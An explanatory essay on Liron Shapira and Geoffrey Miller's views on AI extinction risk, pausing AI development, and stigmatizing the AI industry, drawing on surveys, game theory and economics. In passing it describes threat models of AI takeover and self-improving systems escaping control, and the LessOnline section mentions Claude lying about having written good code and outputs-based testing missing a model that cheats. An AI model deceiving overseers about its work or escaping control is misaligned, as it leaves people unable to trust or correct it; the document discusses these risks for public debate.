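# Liron Shapira and Geoffrey Miller on pausing AI and stigmatizing the AI industry

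## Who are Shapira and Miller, and how likely do they think an AI catastrophe is?

Liron Shapira hosts *Doom Debates*, an interview show about whether artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity. Geoffrey Miller is an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico. Both men put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 50% and want companies to stop trying to build AI that outclasses people. Miller also thinks moral stigma, which would lead people to see AI developers as tainted and shun them, would hold the industry back more than laws or treaties would.

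Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any cognitive task about as well as a capable human. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), which both men fear most, is AI far more capable than all humans at nearly everything. Miller doesn't object to narrow AI, which does one kind of task, such as providing maps or matchmaking. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want.

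Shapira talked with Miller for just under two hours in the podcast episode *Top Professor Condemns AGI Development*, which the podcast directory Metacast dates to 24 July 2025. Most of the first hour covers Miller's career and research, and most of the second covers AI risk.

Miller began working on neural networks and genetic algorithms during his doctorate in cognitive psychology at Stanford, where the neural-network researcher David Rumelhart taught. Genetic algorithms improve a design by varying it and keeping the variants that do best. His most cited paper combines the two methods. He says his first 10 or 20 publications were mostly about machine learning. He then worked on autonomous agents and evolutionary robotics, machines that act in the world rather than answer prompts, but by 1996 he had begun to doubt that this was an ethical career. He spent most of the next 30 years on human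 evolutionary psychology, especially signalling theory, the idea that much of what people do advertises their underlying traits to others. About ten years before the interview, he joined effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of its members worried about extinction, and they drew him back to AI.

Miller's technical work dates from the 1990s, and he told Shapira that he didn't subscribe to any chatbot and mostly encountered AI through Google's answers to his searches. Shapira was generous when he closed the episode by calling Miller "a pretty robust authority figure in this field". Miller does know well how evolution shapes minds, and his most distinctive argument on the show depends on that knowledge.

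In *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, Shapira describes himself as a rationalist, startup founder and software engineer who has read Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic theorist of AI risk, for 20 years. He started Doom Debates in 2024 to get the public used to debating extinction from AI. Viewers have given the show over $200,000, most of it from one donor. He and Miller are allies, and Miller remarked in their conversation that finding "daylight" between them might be a challenge.

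### Two estimates of 50%

Shapira asked Miller for his p(doom), his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Miller said 50%, and Shapira said his was the same. Miller thought a sensible society could lower the probability to 5% this century and a really stupid one could raise it to 80%. Shapira's estimate was less flexible, and most of his hope lay in people coming to their senses and regulating to stop AI.

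Miller then said that what mattered was whether people respect or stigmatize the AI industry, a subject that takes up only this short passage of the two-hour conversation. He called building a social consensus on that question the "highest source of leverage" for AI safety, and regulation and treaties "only a minor component". Although Shapira had just rested his own hopes on regulation, he didn't test the claim. He asked instead whether Miller had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, the 2023 text that ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war, and Miller had.

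Miller's estimate has since drifted upwards. In a speech that September he put it at "well over 50%", which is still within the range he gave in July. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, recorded in June 2026, Shapira still put the chance of doom at 50%, now specifying by 2050. He defined doom as the permanent loss of more than 99% of all future value or, more simply, a future with less value in it than the present. He thought this was about 40% likely by the early 2030s, which leaves only about ten percentage points for the following two decades.

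Shapira and Miller give matching estimates, but the estimates cover different outcomes and time periods. Miller talks about extinction, and he told Shapira that extinction in 2200 would be just as bad as extinction within ten years. Shapira's estimate has a deadline and includes outcomes in which some people survive.

Shapira calls his figure a subjective Bayesian probability, roughly the odds at which a person would bet on something that has never happened. Neither his figure nor Miller's comes from a model or a record of past cases. People can learn whether to trust betting odds by scoring them over many bets, but nobody will be able to do that with human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher, has put the risk at 10–20%, yet he told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).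 People also use "doom" to mean different things, including extinction, the collapse of civilization and the loss of human control.

Sources don't even quote the same person's estimate consistently. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and one of the most pessimistic people in the field, is quoted as putting the chance of catastrophe at 99.99% in Axios, 99.9% in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) and 99% in Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). The implied chance of survival ranges from 0.01% to 1%, a hundredfold difference.

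Shapira is fairly open that his 50% estimate is rough. He doesn't object to someone who says 12%, and he says he uses 50% to show how badly he thinks people who say 0.01% are reasoning.

### How each man expects it to go wrong

In Miller's main scenario, companies and governments believe they are in a race they must not lose, so they keep advancing AI until AGI and then ASI arrive, before anyone knows how to control either. Shapira agrees up to this point but disagrees with Miller about what happens next.

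Shapira expects foom, a very fast rise in an AI's abilities as it improves itself or designs its successors. For example, an AI told to make more money for a business might reason that a smarter AI would do the job better and design one from scratch, perhaps one that needs little data and computing power, more like a human brain. Even without foom, he expects an AI fast enough to message a billion people at once and manipulate each of them separately. Miller takes foom seriously and calls it by far the most dangerous path. He objects only to the idea that an AI would edit its own code line by line, since developers train these systems rather than write them. He would expect the gains to come from better hardware, training data, training methods or architectures.

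This fear has spread well beyond Yudkowsky's readers. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable general models, signed a statement about it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that automated AI research could speed up development until no one can understand or control the results. The signatories described the same mechanism as foom, though they did not predict foom itself.

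The two men disagree most about who will control the first ASI. Miller worries more than most about people who would deliberately give an ASI lethal goals. He listed antinatalists, who think it wrong to bring new beings into a life of suffering, along with apocalyptic sects, religious terrorists and environmentalists who see humanity as a cancer. He thought advocates of open-source AGI were ignoring all of these groups. Shapira agreed that such people would be dangerous, but he doesn't think they will get the chance to direct an ASI. He expects the first lab that builds one to lose control of it, and he thinks it will then pursue its own goals rather than any human's.

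Miller replied with a subtler scenario, which he called the most likely. In it, well-meaning developers try to give an ASI the liberal values of the San Francisco Bay Area, but they have never worked out where those values come from or made them consistent. The ASI takes the values seriously, resolves the inconsistencies itself, and arrives at a goal that ends humanity.

Miller's two fears are in some tension. An ASI that faithfully carried out an antinatalist's wishes would be successfully aligned with that person, but Miller doubts that alignment can succeed at all. Both fears can be right only if training partly works, leaving what he called the "ghosts" of its makers' values in the machine without making it safe. He conceded that he had not articulated the worry very well.

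### Can anyone solve alignment?

Researchers often divide the alignment problem into outer alignment, which is specifying the right goal, and inner alignment, which is getting the trained system to pursue the specified goal. Shapira at first thought Miller considered inner alignment manageable. Miller corrected him, saying he had a hunch, which he could not prove, that both problems are "unsolvable in principle, ever".

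Miller's reasons bear almost entirely on the outer half of the alignment problem. He said that humans are misaligned with one another and share no minimal morality that an ASI could adopt. Religion is an obvious example. According to the show notes for his appearance on the podcast Clearer Thinking, most people hold religious values, but those values differ radically from group to group. He also rejected Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition, on which an AI would aim at what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. These points make it hard to say what an ASI should want on everyone's behalf, but they don't show that a developer could never get a system to pursue some modest, clearly stated goal.

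Shapira's hunch was that both halves are solvable but very hard, and that two decades will not be enough. He compared alignment to P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. Mathematicians have worked on that question for decades, and he would give them even odds of solving it in another 20 years. A two-year deadline would alarm him, and the AI companies' own timelines for superintelligence are about that short.

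At the LessOnline conference in Berkeley in June 2026, Shapira gave a more specific reason for pessimism. Developers mostly judge a system by its outputs, much as a teacher grades a test. A student who cheats gets the same grade as one who has learned the subject, and the teacher finds out only later. This argument doesn't depend on what is solvable in principle, and I find it hard to see anything in Miller's case that supports pessimism as strongly.

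Miller bases his argument for patience on his own field, evolutionary psychology. He told Shapira that natural selection took tens or hundreds of millions of years to produce nervous systems that reliably served the genes behind them. Even now, brains pursue goals that don't reliably lead to survival or children, a failure that evolutionary psychologists call mismatch. AI developers are now in the position of the genes, and they hope that a powerful new nervous system will act in their interest. Miller saw no reason why achieving this should take only a few years.

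Part of this holds up. Selection favoured whatever led to reproduction, and it produced animals that want food and sex because those wants led to offspring in the conditions where they evolved. With contraception, people still want sex, but it no longer leads to offspring. This is a real case of the inner alignment problem, in which an optimizing process produces minds that pursue something other than what it selected for.

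Miller's analogy with natural selection gives him good reason to fear ASI but very little basis for a timescale. Selection has no foresight, and its only feedback is how many descendants an animal leaves, whereas engineers can grade a single answer, change the training data and try again within days. Selection also took hundreds of millions of years to produce language, so if its pace were a guide to engineering, chatbots ought to be impossible. But when a badly wired animal died, its relatives carried on, while a badly aligned ASI might leave nobody to correct the mistake.

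Ishan, one of Shapira's challengers at LessOnline, attacked a related argument. He said a neural network starts out blank, with no leaning towards killing people or saving them, so it should pick up only what training puts there. On his view, when Anthropic's model Claude lies about having written good code, its makers have accidentally trained it to. Shapira replied that before life existed, nobody could have pointed to evidence that self-replicating life was coming, and that superintelligent replicators may be coming in the same way. Ishan answered, rightly, that such a large claim needs evidence. But a blank start is less reassuring than he suggested, because the first living things had no goals either, and selection still ended up producing the wrong ones.

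### Do people who know more worry more?

In his September 2025 speech, Miller said that, in general, the more people know about AI, the higher their p(doom). When he posted the text on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called Arepo asked for evidence. Arepo said that thousands of people at AI companies understand the technology well and keep building it, while worried campaigners publicize the few prominent researchers who become more alarmed. Miller narrowed his claim to knowledge of AI risks and AI safety. He added that most of the billions of people who know nothing about the subject have a p(doom) of zero, and that developers' careers and salaries give them a reason not to learn more.

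Arepo still objected that people who start at zero can only go up, so their increase doesn't show what happens when informed people learn more. Arepo added that the causation may run the other way, since people who are already frightened read more about the danger.

The figure of zero was wrong in any case. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025. Of these, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and presumably few of them had studied alignment.

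The narrowed claim has better support. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with safety concepts. 63% of the whole group had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation. But the most concerned knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, which counts against Miller's original claim. The sample was also small. About one in ten of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

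A survey of this kind also can't resolve Arepo's point about causation. An event on AI risk at Harvard shows how strong the sorting can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was around 50% before the event began. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

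That 5% comes from the strongest available survey of AI researchers, which had 2,778 respondents. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey might be biased towards alarm. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, answers this well. The invitation did not mention risk, and the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The second finding is awkward for Miller too, because people who had barely considered the matter were no less worried than the group as a whole. Those who had thought about it most could still be more worried, since the overall median would not show this.

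Miller suggested that developers avoid learning about the danger, but later evidence contradicts this for at least some of them. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and knows the arguments well, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. This doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, though, since someone who puts the chance at 5% could easily want the same policy.

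*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, has the best recent probability estimates. In May and June 2026, its panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert gave 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow. If progress by 2030 is rapid, meaning AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, the median was 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Shapira's estimate of 50% by 2050 is ten times the panel's rapid-progress figure for that year. Some of the gap exists because he also counts a permanent loss of control in which few people die, but this difference in definitions probably doesn't explain all of it. The panel's optimists and pessimists agreed with both men that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves policy and society less time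 to adapt.

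## Why do they want AI development paused, and what would a pause cost?

Miller told Shapira that he wants a pause partly because alignment could take 10 years, 100 or 10,000. He also thinks the other threats to human survival are modest and manageable, and that life is already very good for most people, so he sees no emergency that would justify gambling on ASI. He would be happy with another 10,000 or even 100,000 years of civilization with only narrow AI. If people a century or a millennium from now think they can control something smarter than themselves, he would trust their judgement.

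Much of this depends on the other threats being manageable. In a 2026 interview with Stephen Casper, an AI governance researcher, Shapira put the risk of nuclear doom over the next century at 5–10% or more. If the risk were 5% every century, the chance of avoiding nuclear doom for 10,000 years would be under 1%. Miller's 10,000 years therefore require a much lower nuclear risk than Shapira estimates. Miller suggests that narrow AI could help, for example by improving nuclear non-proliferation or tracking viruses, but he gave no estimate of how much.

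Shapira wants a pause largely because he thinks the risk from AI is so high. He told Casper that if it were only 5–10%, he would start to become an accelerationist, someone who wants AI developed faster, since a good AI might help prevent nuclear war. Casper does put the risk at 5–10%, but he still supports a slowdown. He would tax AI companies, make them liable for more of the harm they cause and restrict their resources, to make development about ten times slower.

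### What would Shapira stop?

Shapira backs an international treaty to pause the development of superintelligence. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, a livestream from June 2026, he said he would halt capability upgrades to frontier models, probably immediately, but keep every existing model running. He would use the time for theoretical work on what a superintelligence would want and how it would behave in the long run, and consider lifting the pause once researchers had some answers. He can't say where the point of no return is, so at minimum he wants governments and companies to get ready to pause. He also admitted policy is not his speciality.

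The US government had just used export controls to block Claude Fable, an Anthropic model. Shapira thought officials had handled it like a "clown show", but he welcomed the precedent because people in the industry could no longer say that government would never step in. The precedent is limited, because one government blocked one company's product, whereas a treaty would need rivals to stop together. The ban also didn't last, and in November Anthropic put a newer version on general release (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

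Prakash Narayanan, one of the livestream's hosts, objected that the industry was about to spend $1–1.5 trillion on computing infrastructure over two years, and that a pause would leave investors without the growth they needed and cause a depression. Shapira replied that the money was already spent and that today's models could still create trillions of dollars of value. He overlooked that Narayanan was talking about spending over the next two years, but the pause he proposed would still let data centres sell the use of existing models.

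### How many lives would a delay cost?

Shapira himself raised the most serious objection to a pause. He told Miller that if AI would cure disease and ageing, slowing it by a couple of decades could lead to billions of deaths. *The costs of caution*, a post from the blog Planned Obsolescence, makes the same objection, although its author wants AI development to go much more slowly. About 150,000 people die every day, and sufficiently advanced technology could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths.

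Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, estimated this tradeoff in a 2025 exchange there with Miller and others. About 650 million of the 8.23 billion people now alive, or 8%, will die within ten years, which is roughly 0.8% a year. If AGI would end ageing as soon as it arrived, and only people now alive matter, then postponing it by a year would deprive 0.8% of them of their chance of a very long life. The delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the probability of extinction by a similar amount, which Habryka rounded to one percentage point.

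A pause doesn't have to improve safety as much when the risk is high, because some of the people who die waiting would have died anyway when AGI killed everyone. If the risk is 50%, as Shapira and Miller estimate, launching now saves half of the living on average. After a year's wait, 99.2% of them are still alive, so the chance of a safe launch has to rise only from 50% to about 50.4% to save as many people. A pause that made any real progress on alignment would easily raise it that much. But if Miller is right that alignment is unsolvable, waiting never makes a launch safer, and the choice is between building ASI now and never building it.

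The philosopher Nick Bostrom has examined that choice, again counting only people now alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that the average person has 40 years left without ASI. If ASI cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching then beats never launching as long as the extinction risk, x, satisfies

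(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below about 97%. At 50%, launching gives an expected 700 years against 40.

When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, he finds that a delay is often worthwhile, but usually one of months or a few years. He would generally place the delay after AGI exists and before its full deployment, when researchers can study the real system.

These results depend heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If ASI added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Launching at a 50% risk would then be a bad bet even for someone who cared only about people now alive.

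Counting future people changes the result far more. If humanity lasted another 10,000 years, as Miller hopes, with 100 million births a year, that would add a trillion people. A year's delay would still lose about 65 million lives, but extinction would now lose over a trillion, so the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about 1 in 15,000. Many philosophers would give people who may never exist less weight than the living. At a tenth of the weight, the delay would need to cut the risk by about 1 in 1,700.

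Habryka does care about future people and was showing what ignoring them would lead to. Anyone who kept accepting a 1% risk of extinction for each year of faster progress would more likely than not end humanity within a century. Another participant replied that the choice wouldn't recur, because there would be no similar gamble after ASI. That is a fair objection to the century figure, but the same person thought a delay of about ten years probably made sense even if only people alive today counted.

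Miller asked why any sane person would ignore future people. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reacts similarly to Bostrom's paper and calls the case for acceleration abhorrent. He is 58, and by Bostrom's reasoning older people have more to gain from an early launch.

### Would ASI cure ageing?

Miller's main reply is that ASI would not "magically solve longevity." He told Shapira that clinical trials take a long time however clever the drug's designer is, and that anyone who wants longer lives should fund longevity research. In the exchange with Habryka, he said that the AI industry was spending about $200 billion a year on research, while longevity research got far less than $10 billion. He thought spending the larger sum directly on longevity would do at least as much to extend lives as spending it on AI, with almost no risk of extinction.

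Habryka guessed the opposite, that money spent on AGI would do much more for longevity, because "humanity just isn't very good at turning money into medical progress on demand". Neither man offered evidence on the rate of return. Miller's comparison also depends on the money being available for longevity research. Investors put billions into AI because they expect to own a valuable business, and a ban on ASI would not make them fund biology instead.

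Miller developed the argument in *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases and 'solve longevity'*, which he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2026. Language and image models learned from billions of examples of text and art, but no comparable collection of data covers the chemistry of human bodies, and privacy laws would make it hard to build one. Developers could also improve chatbots quickly because people can judge an answer in seconds, but a treatment for ageing might take decades to show its side effects.

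One commenter replied that an ASI could run trillions of miniature laboratory experiments, test treatments on short-lived animals such as worms, and perhaps simulate biology from basic physics. Miller called this "wildly speculative", and he was right about the simulation, since nobody knows how to simulate a whole ageing body from its molecules. But the experiments wouldn't need the data he says is missing, because they would be run to produce it. Another commenter accepted that real-world experiments would take time but still expected results within a decade.

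Miller's point about slow trials is weaker than he thinks. If ASI found a treatment in a year and trials took another 15, a one-year delay in building ASI would still delay the treatment by a year. Slow trials do weaken Bostrom's case for haste, because fewer people now alive would benefit. But to argue that a pause wouldn't delay treatments at all, Miller would have to show that ASI would find them no faster than human researchers using narrow AI.

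### Had AI done more good than harm?

Shapira thinks the biggest obstacle to stopping is how useful AI has been. Each new model improves people's lives a little, so it is hard to persuade anyone to give up the next one. In July 2025 Miller would not agree that AI had been net positive so far. Shapira cited OpenAI's revenue of $14 billion a year and ChatGPT's 800 million users, and said that his own business paid for AI because it was useful. Miller answered that people were "paying for an exciting new toy" and that the industry might be a bubble. He couldn't see that AI had reduced the risk of nuclear war or pandemics, promoted peace or made lives more meaningful.

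Shapira and Miller were partly answering different questions, since a technology can do more good than harm without solving any of civilization's biggest problems. But revenue doesn't prove Shapira's point, because it reflects what customers will pay and leaves out harm to everyone else, such as the cheating that forced Miller to go back to paper tests.

By late 2026, the "toy" description looked much less accurate. Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). That was more than OpenAI's annual revenue when the two men spoke. But Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, so Miller could still be right about a bubble.

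AI has also had a clear medical benefit. In a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms (Gommers et al., 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*). However, this is narrow AI, which Miller already favours.

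The jobs data are less encouraging. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Shapira has the stronger argument about usefulness, but nobody has added up the gains and losses well enough to settle the wider debate.

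### Would the United States and China both stop?

A pause in one country would achieve little if another country built ASI anyway. Miller thinks China would stop if its leaders understood the danger. "Whoever builds ASI first loses", he told Shapira, and so does everyone else. He supported his prediction about China with sweeping claims that Chinese leaders are smarter and more far-sighted than American ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives a better reason for hope, which is that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to ASI.

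A simple game shows what Miller's claim requires. Give each country 0 if neither builds ASI, +50 if it alone controls ASI, −50 if its rival does, and −100 if ASI destroys them both. If both build, each has an equal chance of getting there first. The numbers are only illustrative. If both governments are certain that nobody can control ASI, the scores (the United States first, then China) are:

| | China stops | China builds |
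|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 0, 0 | −100, −100 |
| **US builds** | −100, −100 | −100, −100 |

Neither country can gain by building, so an agreement to stop is stable. Now suppose both think that whoever builds ASI has an 80% chance of controlling it:

| | China stops | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 0, 0 | −60, +20 |
| **US builds** | +20, −60 | −20, −20 |

Each country now does better by building, whatever the other does, but both end up at −20 when they could have had 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Miller says doesn't apply. One optimistic government is enough to restart the race. If the United States alone believes the 80% figure, it will build, and China then does better by building too, unless it is certain that control is impossible.

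At a 50% chance of control, building alone scores −25, so each country prefers to stop if the other stops. But if one builds, the other gets −50 by joining in and −75 by holding back. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that it is the best model of a race to ASI. The outcome is stable if both countries stop or if both race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. With the scores used here, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma once governments put the chance of control above two-thirds. Miller's plan therefore depends on persuading both governments that control is unlikely, and then on each being able to check that the other has stopped.

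Checking compliance is possible in principle because frontier AI needs huge numbers of advanced chips, which very few companies can make. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to superintelligence, made this point in Shapira's *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*. MIRI researchers have drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its members would ban ASI and any work that materially advances towards it, and accept verification. Only members could run chips capable of contributing to ASI. They would also help stop non-members from building it, or at least not obstruct the effort.

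Algorithm research is much harder to monitor than a data centre, and it may reduce the number of chips a dangerous system needs. Bostrom warns that if hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could leap forward dangerously when the pause ends, or ASI could eventually run on consumer machines that nobody can police. He also warns that countries may cheat through secret programmes, that an exemption for national security would push AI into the military, and that strict enforcement could make governments more totalitarian. Shapira accepts that slowing down is hard and calls the choice "a rock and a hard place", because building a superintelligence without killing everyone is hard too.

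### Where did governments and companies stand in late 2026?

The United States and China were discussing AI safety, but not a pause. When Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September, he urged safeguards and Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety.

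In November the leaders met again in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called for cooperation on safety, while Trump rejected global regulation. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would limit how armies use AI but leave both countries free to build ASI. Neither government had publicly adopted Miller's view that whoever builds ASI first loses.

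Company leaders sounded more willing to slow down, at least if they did it together. Early in 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a pause "fundamentally untenable" in an essay. Shapira pointed out that Amodei had also said he would slow down if he could cooperate with Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and the other labs. Those positions are compatible if Amodei thinks they won't cooperate, but as Stewart said, telling everyone coordination is impossible makes it less likely. By June, Nathan Labenz, who hosted the livestream with Narayanan, was describing OpenAI and Anthropic as at least open to a coordinated slowdown.

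On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one. The companies would not need a waiver for a pause ordered by Congress, because obeying a law is not an agreement between competitors.

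## How is moral stigma supposed to slow AI, and has it done so?

Miller set out his theory of stigma in a May 2023 essay for a contest on how likely AGI was to arrive by 2043, run by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He thought an angry public might cut off the field's money and talent. Many forecasters ask how hard AGI is to build and assume that both will keep flowing in. He wrote that he was predicting a backlash, not judging whether it would be good, but in the comments he said he expected to end up recommending one. By 2025 he wanted people to stigmatize "anyone associated with building AGI/ASI", and to start immediately.

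The theory begins with harm from narrow AI. Miller thought AI could put millions of lawyers, accountants and software engineers out of work, who would then have the education, savings and free time to organize. Customized pornography and sexual chatbots would disgust both religious conservatives and feminists. Terrorists and stalkers could kill people with drones or hacked self-driving cars. He thought that after decades of films like *The Terminator*, the public would need little persuading that AI itself was to blame.

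Outrage then spreads from the harm to the people behind it. Miller argued that moral disgust works like contagion, so anyone close to an evil activity seems tainted too. In his account, researchers would lose friends and spouses, Google would be tainted because it owns DeepMind, and even caterers and landlords would turn AI companies away. He described four chokepoints, resources that AGI development needs and stigma could cut off: talent, funding, suppliers and legal permission.

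One early commenter on LessWrong noted that Miller's argument about sex would also have predicted bans on the internet and video games. Another, Max, expected a backlash but doubted that it would slow AI much. Max thought that misuse of narrow AI would trigger the backlash but that most of the danger lay elsewhere, so the public would probably demand the wrong remedies.

### Would researchers leave?

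Miller thinks AI researchers are unusually easy to shame. They are used to prestige, and they could move to well-paid jobs in cybersecurity or gaming. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, studied how people in general respond to such a choice. In their model, a worker accepts a job if

w − c − a × m ≥ u,

where w is the wage, c is the effort the job takes, m is how immoral people think the job is, a is how much this worker minds that, and u is the value of the worker's best alternative. When m rises, the workers with the highest a turn the job down first, and employers have to pay more to attract enough of the others. A worker whose a is zero doesn't respond to the stigma at all.

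Schneider and his co-authors asked people in Switzerland to rate the morality of various industries and compared the ratings with wages from 2010 to 2016. An industry that scored one standard deviation higher on immorality paid 7.4% to 14.8% more, depending on which industries they included and who rated them. The researchers controlled for age, experience, managerial duties and other differences, but arms makers and lenders may still pay more for reasons unrelated to stigma.

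So they also ran laboratory experiments. Participants competed over 15 rounds for jobs advising a client who had to pick one of ten options. The adviser recommended a good option in the neutral version, but in the immoral version had to recommend the only bad one, which cost the client money and reduced a donation for treating children with malaria. Pay stayed higher for the immoral job, and people who had been willing to lie for money in an earlier game were more likely to take it.

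A pay rise of 7–15% wouldn't close a frontier AI company. But Miller imagined a much harsher stigma, with the public viewing AI researchers much as it views sex offenders, and we can't infer the effect of that from wages in Swiss tobacco firms. The experiments do suggest that stigma first drives out the people who care most about behaving well and leaves those who care least. Miller similarly says in his essay that researchers in fields such as his own have become "self-selected for orneriness", but he expects AI researchers to leave rather than become hardened to stigma.

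A second experiment had less bleak results. The number of jobs was fixed, so anyone who refused one was replaced, and workers could give up some of their pay to reduce the harm they did. Scrupulous people still tended to avoid the immoral job, even though taking it would have let them do some good. Yet the people who took it reduced harm more often than people in a matching moral job increased the benefit. The researchers hadn't expected this, and one of their tentative explanations was that the immoral job's higher pay made generosity easier to afford.

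Better evidence for Miller comes from the pay people give up to work somewhere they approve of. In *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2020) found that workers earn less at more environmentally sustainable firms. According to a University of Hong Kong summary of the study, people who moved to a more sustainable firm took an average pay cut of 5.6%, and the gap was especially large among the highly skilled. Frontier AI companies compete for such workers. A company that recruits them by promising to make AI safe may be getting a similar discount, which it would lose if the promise stopped sounding respectable.

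All of this assumes the stigma reaches the researchers. In a 2025 forum exchange, a commenter called Matrice doubted it would, because AI developers mostly socialize with other developers and people who share their optimism. Matrice preferred boycotting the big technology companies. Miller thought it unrealistic to expect hundreds of millions of people to give up Gmail or Windows, and he still favored personal disapproval from people who know the developers.

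In a June 2026 interview with Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun, who has spent time among AI researchers in San Francisco, described a world much closer to Matrice's. She said most people don't know anyone who works at an AI lab. Inside Silicon Valley, "doomer" is the lowest-status label, and she thinks it discourages impressionable young people from working on safety. Stigma there, where Miller most needs it to work, currently falls on people who agree with him.

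### Would investors leave?

Miller predicted that squeamish investors would sell their shares and that the falling price would panic others into selling. A company like Google would then have to drop its AI division or face a hostile takeover.

Industries that already carry a stigma haven't collapsed in this way. Hong and Kacperczyk (2009), in *The price of sin*, compared American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies with similar firms in other industries. Institutions held about 23% of the shares in these "sin stocks", against 28% for the comparison firms. Pension funds and universities avoided sin stocks, but mutual funds did not. From 1965 to 2006, these stocks were valued 15–20% lower than the comparison firms and returned 0.26 percentage points more per month, or about 3 points more per year. Stigma lowered the share prices, which raised returns for investors willing to own them,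 though part of the extra return probably compensated for the risk of lawsuits.

Divestment campaigns seem to do even less. When investors sell existing shares, the company loses no money, and the sale hurts it only if a lower share price makes new capital more expensive. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) estimates that divestment raises the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points. The effect is small because socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of US stock market wealth, and other investors will readily buy what they sell, since the shares they shun behave much like the rest of the market. Stanford GSB's *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies* reports that the increase is 8 basis points when calculated with a far more generous estimate of ethical investing, from a trade group that promotes it.

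For a company raising $1 billion, 0.44 basis points is $44,000 a year and 8 basis points is $800,000. The sin-stock figure would be about $31 million, a large sum but little reason to abandon a business that investors expect to be worth trillions. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that ethical investors would need to make up more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

Banks may have more power than shareholders because they provide new money. In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, Green and Vallee (2024) found that when banks stopped financing coal, coal companies struggled to replace the loans, and power plants were more likely to close if their owners had relied on those banks. The published version estimates the reduction in greenhouse gas emissions at 0.62 gigatons.

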